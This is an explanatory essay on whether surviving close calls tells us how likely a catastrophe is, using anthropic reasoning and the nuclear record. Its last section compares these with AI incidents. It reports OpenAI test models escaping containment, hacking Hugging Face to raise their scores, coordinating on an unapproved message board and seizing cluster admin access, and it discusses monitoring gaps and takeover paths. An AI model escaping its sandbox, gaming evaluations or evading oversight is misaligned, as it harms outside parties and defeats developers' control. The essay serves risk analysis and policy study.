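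Jacob can estimate how biased a coin is by flipping it many times and calculating the frequency of heads. Suppose he also has a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads, but the dog stays quiet throughout. Once Jacob knows how many heads there were, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence, because the chance of silence depends only on the number of heads. The same reasoning applies to the volcano, with an eruption in place of heads and a fatal eruption in place of a bark.

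The next case adds an observer on Mars, Jill, who is in no danger from the volcano and would have been there to see life on Earth end. She has watched a series of eruptions, none of them fatal, so she is in Jacob's position and should trust the frequency. Jack can know everything that Jill knows about the Earth's history. He also knows that he is Jack and not Jill, but this is no more likely on one value of *P* than on another, so he should give the same estimate as she does. His beliefs should depend only on the evidence he has, even though he could never have observed a fatal eruption.

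The factor of 5.5 is a correct answer to a different question. It tells us what survivors will see if *P* is 1/2. It doesn't tell us what *P* is if survivors see one eruption in eleven periods, because that also depends on how likely they were to survive. Suppose *Q* is 0.1 and Jack is choosing between *P* = 1/2 and *P* = 1/11:

| Evidence | Probability if *P* = 1/2 | Probability if *P* = 1/11 | Odds |
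|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for the lower rate |
| One eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% | 3.9 to 1 for the higher rate |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for the lower rate |

Multiplying the observed rate by 5.5 uses the middle row and ignores the top one. Thomas calls this a form of base-rate neglect, like trusting a medical test without asking how common the disease is. With a long record, the two effects cancel, and the best estimate is the observed frequency.

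A similar lesson follows when Ćirković and colleagues extend their model to a series of disasters of unknown lethality. The more of these disasters observers find in their past, the less likely it is that such disasters are usually fatal. If every lethality from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start, the average estimate after ten survived disasters is one in twelve, or about 8%. Barrett and colleagues used the same rule for false alarms, and the result here depends just as heavily on the starting assumption. But surviving more disasters still lowers the estimate, as we would ordinarily expect, so ten survived incidents are a reason to doubt that each had a 25% chance of killing us.

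Survivorship bias can be real. In another of Thomas's examples, David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. He learns nothing about the diet, because he would have found some centenarians even if it were unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, he would have learned a lot. The defender of the shadow thinks we are like the centenarians. Jill's case is meant to show that we aren't, since she has the same evidence as Jack even though she did not choose the Earth for having survived.

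We also can't learn about a risk from surviving it if we already know how large it was. The blog post *datasets that change the odds you exist* describes a dinner party at which the guests have to play Russian roulette and the survivors can then bet on a second round. If you know that your revolver is either empty or full, surviving proves that it is empty. But if you know that every revolver has bullets in half its chambers, you survived by luck and have no reason to change your estimate of the risk in the next round. Similarly, a historian who was somehow certain that the B-59 incident had a 25% chance of starting a war would have no reason to revise that number just because no war started. We don't have that kind of certainty about the risk of the Cold War, so our survival is informative.

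### Two rules for reasoning from your own existence

Thomas relies on the view that, in ordinary situations, our confidence in an event should match its known chance, even if the event affects how many people will exist. Philosophers disagree about this, because they disagree about what your own existence is evidence for. There are two standard rules:

- **The self-sampling assumption.** Give each possible world its ordinary probability, then reason as if you were a random observer within whichever world is real.
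- **The self-indication assumption.** Do the same, but first give extra weight to worlds with more observers, in proportion to their number.

These can give very different answers, but in the simplest version of the Cold War there is no anthropic shadow under either.

Suppose you think it equally likely that the Cold War had a 1% chance and a 50% chance of ending in a war that killed everyone. Call these the safe and dangerous hypotheses. A billion people live before the Cold War, and another billion live after it if there is no war. You find yourself alive afterwards. Without any special rule, the probability of the dangerous hypothesis is now

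(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 34%

According to the shadow argument it should stay at 50%, because you would have found yourself alive in either case.

Under self-sampling, you start with a 50% probability for the dangerous hypothesis. Under either hypothesis, half of all observers in any world without a war live after the Cold War, so this fraction cancels out and you end at 34%. Under self-indication, you start at about 43%, because the dangerous hypothesis leads to fewer people on average. That starting point already includes part of the evidence, and learning that you live after the Cold War lowers the probability to 34%. The two rules agree because every world that fits what you know contains the same two billion people. *Anthropics made easy?* also concludes that surviving the Cold War must be evidence of safety, because survival obviously isn't evidence of danger and is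 unlikely to be neutral.

The rules give different answers again if the two hypotheses also imply different futures. If a dangerous world is likely to have a nuclear war next century, fewer people will ever live in it, and self-sampling makes it more probable that you are in one. This is a version of the doomsday argument, which says that we are probably not among the very first of a vast number of humans. It may be a reason for pessimism, but it applies to anything that might cut the future short, and it doesn't depend on a bias in the Cold War record.

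Self-sampling gives the anthropic shadow's 50% only under two further assumptions. The first is that there are so many worlds that some survive on either hypothesis. The second is that only people who live after the Cold War count as observers. Every observer then finds a past without a war, whatever the risk was, so finding one is no evidence about the risk. If people who lived before the Cold War are also counted, the probability of the dangerous hypothesis falls to about 40%.

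It is hard to see why anyone should accept both assumptions. Suppose a woman has eaten the same unidentified mushroom every week for a year. If she counts only survivors as observers, and believes there are enough worlds that she would survive in some of them even if the mushroom were deadly, she can't conclude that it isn't, even though a neighbour who has watched her eat it can.

### Turchin's defence

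Turchin accepts that self-indication is a strong argument against extreme versions of the anthropic shadow, but thinks it does not refute weaker ones. One reason is that some dangers may come with any habitable planet. Asteroid and comet impacts could have killed us, but they may have created the Moon, brought water to the Earth and cleared the way for mammals. If no planet without impacts can produce observers, we could not have found ourselves on a safer one.

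Another reason is that risky worlds may be more common. Turchin imagines 10,000 planets with a 1% chance of survival and ten with no risk at all. A hundred of the risky planets survive, along with all ten safe ones, so a random survivor is probably on a risky planet. This is correct, but it isn't an example of the shadow. Survival lowers the odds in favour of a risky planet from 1,000:1 to 10:1, which makes it strong evidence of safety. A risky planet is still more likely only because the starting odds favoured it so heavily. Nobody has given a comparable reason to start by assuming that nuclear deterrence is dangerous.

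Turchin also counts as observers only people able to think about questions like the anthropic shadow, who have existed in any number for only about fifty years. This is close to the narrow definition that the shadow needs, but it works better for asteroids than for nuclear war, because people have been discussing these questions since the 1970s and could have died in a nuclear war at any time since then. Even while defending the shadow, Turchin accepts that the years without a war are evidence against a very high risk. If a nuclear war typically came within ten years, we would be unlikely to find ourselves 75 years into the nuclear age.

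Turchin considers three typical waiting times for a war, 10, 100 and 1,000 years, and prefers 100. Survival alone does not support this choice. If these are median times, the chance of 75 years without a war is about 0.6% for 10 years, 59% for 100 and 95% for 1,000. Survival therefore counts heavily against 10 years but slightly favours 1,000 over 100. Turchin rejects 1,000 years because it would make us surprisingly early, which again relies on the doomsday argument.

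The title of Turchin's paper refers to a further claim, that a world which has survived by luck may be like an overinflated balloon, where a disaster is long overdue and a small human action could set it off. For the climate or a particle collider, the worry is that people are doing something new. But close calls have already tested the nuclear peace several times. None led to nuclear war, which is some evidence that the peace is not quite so fragile.

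### How many people would a nuclear war have left?

Even if Thomas is wrong, the shadow is dark only where a catastrophe leaves almost no observers. Kaufman (2013), in *Anthropic Arguments and MAD*, pointed out that a war between the United States and the Soviet Union would have killed billions but still left many people alive. (MAD is mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed.) The strength of any bias then depends on how today's population compares with the one we would have had after a war. In the formula, *Q* becomes the share of people who would be here anyway. With *P* at 0.5, the overconfidence factor is:

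| Population after a nuclear war, compared with no war | Overconfidence factor |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 5.5 |
| 5% | 10.5 |

*Nuclear Fine-Tuning* uses the bottom row, though the 5% is a simplifying assumption rather than a forecast. The paper cites an estimate of more than 90 million dead and injured in the first few hours of a war, only about 1% of the people now alive. Nearly all of the remaining loss would have to come from collapsed infrastructure, economic damage and a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests.

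Even if we grant the many worlds, the sampling and the 95% death toll, our peaceful record is also still some evidence of safety. Suppose, as the essay does for the sake of argument, that 95% of worlds had a nuclear catastrophe before 2020, and that each of these has 5% of our population. Because there are so many of these worlds, 49% of all people would still live in one, and the chance of finding no nuclear war in our past would be about half. If only 5% of worlds had a catastrophe, almost everyone would find a peaceful record. Our record therefore favours the safer hypothesis by about two to one. Ordinary reasoning would make the ratio 19 to 1, so on these assumptions the shadow weakens the evidence a good deal.

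Smaller nuclear wars would be even easier to observe. If B-59 had fired its torpedo and the fighting had stopped there, about as many people would be alive today, and they would know about it. The same is true of a war that destroyed a few cities. If each of the famous incidents had been very likely to end in the use of a nuclear weapon, we might expect at least one to have led to a limited exchange. Survivorship bias can't explain why none did.

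### What secrecy hides

Ćirković and colleagues distinguish the shadow from more familiar selection effects, such as erosion wearing away old craters. The nuclear record also has gaps of the familiar kind, because governments classify documents and witnesses die or keep quiet. In Thomas's example, Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes, so she learns little from her catch about the smaller fish in the pond. Historians who rely on released documents and willing witnesses likewise learn little about the incidents these sources leave out, and nobody knows how much is missing.

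This bias can understate or overstate the danger. Governments have reason to hide their most embarrassing failures, so the worst incidents may be missing. But people also retell frightening stories more often than dull ones, so a list built from famous cases will contain too many that sound as if they nearly ended in war. Hidden incidents that nobody took seriously would barely change the estimated risk, because the estimate hardly depends on the number of incidents listed. A single hidden case in which a leader had ordered a launch and a subordinate had refused would change it much more.

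Missing evidence can sometimes turn up later, as the Soviet submariners' testimony did, but the anthropic shadow can't be corrected this way because its missing observers are dead. Another archive could show that a forgotten alarm reached a president, or that a famous one never left the operators' room.

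## Can AI incidents be used as close calls in the same way?

The AI Incident Database lists Petrov's false alarm as *Incident 27*, and its editors class it as a near miss, though the satellite software of 1983 was hardly AI in today's sense. Many people hope that AI incidents can warn of an AI catastrophe in the way that nuclear close calls may warn of a nuclear war.

### Who has drawn the parallel

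*Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (Tegmark, 2015) used Petrov's case to argue against handing military decisions to computers. Armed forces would want machines that follow protocol more reliably than people do, but Petrov departed from protocol "because he was human." A computer would have followed it, and a war might have resulted. Tegmark also feared that leaders would believe a computer's map of incoming missiles without knowing how the computer had reached its conclusion.

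The first argument is weaker than it sounds, because programmers could write Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm, such as the small number of missiles, into a protocol. A rule-following machine could not, however, act on a reason its designers hadn't thought of. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* extends Tegmark's argument to the Cuban crisis and Able Archer, where an AI trained on the doctrine of the time might have recommended an attack or a nuclear alert. It also concedes that a very good AI might have shown restraint, perhaps more than some people would have.

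Governments may have a motive to remove people like Petrov from the process, because a nuclear threat is more frightening if nobody can refuse to carry it out. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this on British members of parliament and the British public, using an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia. Threats backed by an automated launch system were somewhat more credible or effective than threats that left people in control, though the results varied between samples. The closest real precedent is the Soviet "Dead Hand". If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and it had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, so a person still made the final decision.

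Most other writers use nuclear history to argue about policy, not probability. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and sorts them into four areas, from the early control of new technologies to domestic safety rules. None of the four is estimating the chance of a disaster. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, unlike nuclear weapons. Hatz replies that such differences can make the comparison useful, for example by showing which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

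### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The models left the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would raise their scores. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face disclosed the attack before it knew who was behind it, and that OpenAI came forward five days later.

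The evidence is much better than it is for B-59. Both companies published accounts within days, and OpenAI then let in outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. People had believed that one or two AI agents carried out the attack. The investigators found about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. The first account was wrong by a factor of several hundred, but it was corrected in about five weeks, compared with forty years for B-59.

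OpenAI still controlled what the investigators saw. Wijk and colleagues state that the company redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Their review covers events only up to 13 July.

The immediate harm was limited, though Booth noted that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Most of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, when agents in a separate test gained administrator access to one of its own computing clusters (80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* gives this timeline). We know why Petrov acted as he did, but we don't know whether a safeguard stopped most of these agents or they stopped for some unrelated reason, so it is harder to say what prevented a worse outcome.

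Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thought the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 471*). The route Cotra had in mind starts with AI agents taking over the company that built them, which makes the break-in at OpenAI's own cluster the more worrying detail. But being more than halfway to a takeover doesn't mean that a takeover had a more than 50% chance of happening. To get from this attack to a takeover, the agents would have needed to pursue a goal beyond a better score, keep control after people noticed them and defeat everyone who then tried to shut them down. Nobody has measured how likely any of these steps is.

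### Early warning or artefact of a test?

Ajeya Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, asked what we should expect from much more powerful models if developers can't contain this one. On this view, the developer's loss of control over its models, and its failure to notice despite earlier chances, matter much more than the size of the harm. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) traces the first missed signs to late May.

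Sceptics think the test produced the behaviour, because OpenAI had told its models to hack. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," the computer security professor Alan Woodward told Scientific American, adding that the agent had not gone rogue. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited nuclear plants, pointed out that the test environment was never truly sealed, whereas nuclear plants often physically disconnect their systems from the internet. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company did not by default monitor models under evaluation, though it carefully monitored agents working elsewhere in the company. If so, the attack may be better evidence of poor security during testing than of the risks from the models that customers use.

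These objections are good reasons not to read the attack as evidence of malice, or as a measure of how often AI agents in ordinary use will attack somebody. But they don't make it an artefact. That word would fit better if the target had been fictional and the investigators had deliberately created the temptation, whereas this target was a real company that nobody had asked the models to attack. OpenAI at first treated the episode mainly as a security problem, but later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the models had turned to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", and customers set hard tasks too. Weak guards around the newest models are also a danger in their own right, whatever the models intend.

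### A false report about a Chinese ship

The other case came from real use rather than a laboratory, and reporters revealed it. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false. American forces prepared to board the ship, and military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the mistake.

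This account comes entirely from CNN's unnamed sources, one of whom thought the episode "almost started a war". Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) noted in October that nobody had independently verified the report. We don't know how the analyst used the model or who caught the error.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, compared the analyst with Petrov. A person was in charge in this case and still passed on the machine's mistake, although the usual lesson of Petrov's story is to keep a person in charge of the decision. Keating blames automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much and to overlook problems they have not flagged. This bias is close to Tegmark's second fear, about leaders who trust conclusions they can't trace.

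In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) goes further, arguing that the incident could have led to human extinction and deserves more attention than the laboratory incidents, whose path to catastrophe remains vague. The path is easier to describe here (a forced boarding, a Chinese response, a wider war and then nuclear weapons), but that doesn't make it likely. In 1993 the United States wrongly believed that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The dispute angered the Chinese government but ended after some weeks with an inspection in a Saudi port. Intelligence mistakes like this predate AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that "we always had bad intel officers". AI may make their mistakes more frequent or more convincing, but one anonymous account isn't enough to establish that.

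### What gets recorded

A nuclear close call is a near miss for one specific outcome, whereas AI registers collect harms of every kind. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but reporting is voluntary. The Independent reported that the database logged a record 253 incidents in 2024 and expected more for 2025. That count is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) noted that such databases then consisted mainly of journalists' investigations. A rising count could therefore reflect more failures, more use of AI or more reporters covering the subject.

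The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that separates incidents, in which an AI system has caused harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. This too is voluntary, and it draws on news reports. A near miss would naturally be a hazard, but an event that stops short of catastrophe can still do enough harm to count as an incident. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) labels the Hugging Face attack an incident on the grounds that it disrupted critical infrastructure, and an AI wrote that reasoning. The label reflects the small harm that happened, not the large one that people worry about. A second entry, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), covers the same attack along with escapes by Meta's and Anthropic's models, so anyone who adds up entries will count the attack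 twice.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines as those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers do not have to report even an alarming event as a serious incident if it led to none of these.

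California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Three of its triggers require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Another trigger, a model deceiving its developer to subvert safety controls, requires no harm, according to a National Law Review summary. State officials decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered new safety rules (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Developers submit their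 SB 53 reports confidentially, so outsiders can't use them to build a list of incidents.

Older industries also track events that harm no one. American nuclear power regulators require reports of many events that are only precursors to harm, and the National Institutes of Health count any escape of an organism from containment, even a spill that was never close to making anyone ill. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes similar rules for AI. Under those rules, the Hugging Face attack would have been reportable as soon as the first agent escaped.

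### What repeated tests can add

AI developers can put the same model back into the same situation a thousand times, whereas historians can't rerun the crisis aboard B-59 with another captain. If the model never escapes in 1,000 independent runs, the method that gives an upper bound of about 4% on the yearly risk of nuclear war gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the chance of escape per run. Developers can also change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the task, to find out what caused the behaviour.

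Repeating a test has limits, though. A developer that runs the test another 1,000 times at a risk of 0.3% per run has a 95% chance of at least one escape. The runs must also be independent. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were helping each other, so they are closer to one event than to 700. Only people with access to a model can repeat a test on it, and the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI had not released.

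The results also go out of date quickly. Barrett and colleagues could treat 37 years of missile warning as roughly one system, but an AI developer replaces its models within months. A new model may be better behaved, or it may be more capable of escaping. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and consequential as capabilities improve. If that is right, a rate calculated from past incidents will be too low.

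Even if we measured the escape rate perfectly, we still wouldn't know the escalation probability, which may be harder to estimate for AI than for nuclear war. Kennedy and Bundy were estimating the odds of the same war, whereas AI researchers disagree about what the catastrophe would be and whether a path to it exists. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Biddle quotes, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at over 10%, while Biddle finds the proposed mechanisms too fuzzy to assess. More tests of the same kind won't settle this disagreement, because a safe test has to stop before the disputed steps.

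Finally, developers choose much of what the public learns. No law compelled OpenAI to disclose the attack, and an employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens more across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the worst. A complete log would also need to include uneventful runs, because otherwise nobody can tell whether dozens of incidents came from a thousand runs or a hundred million.
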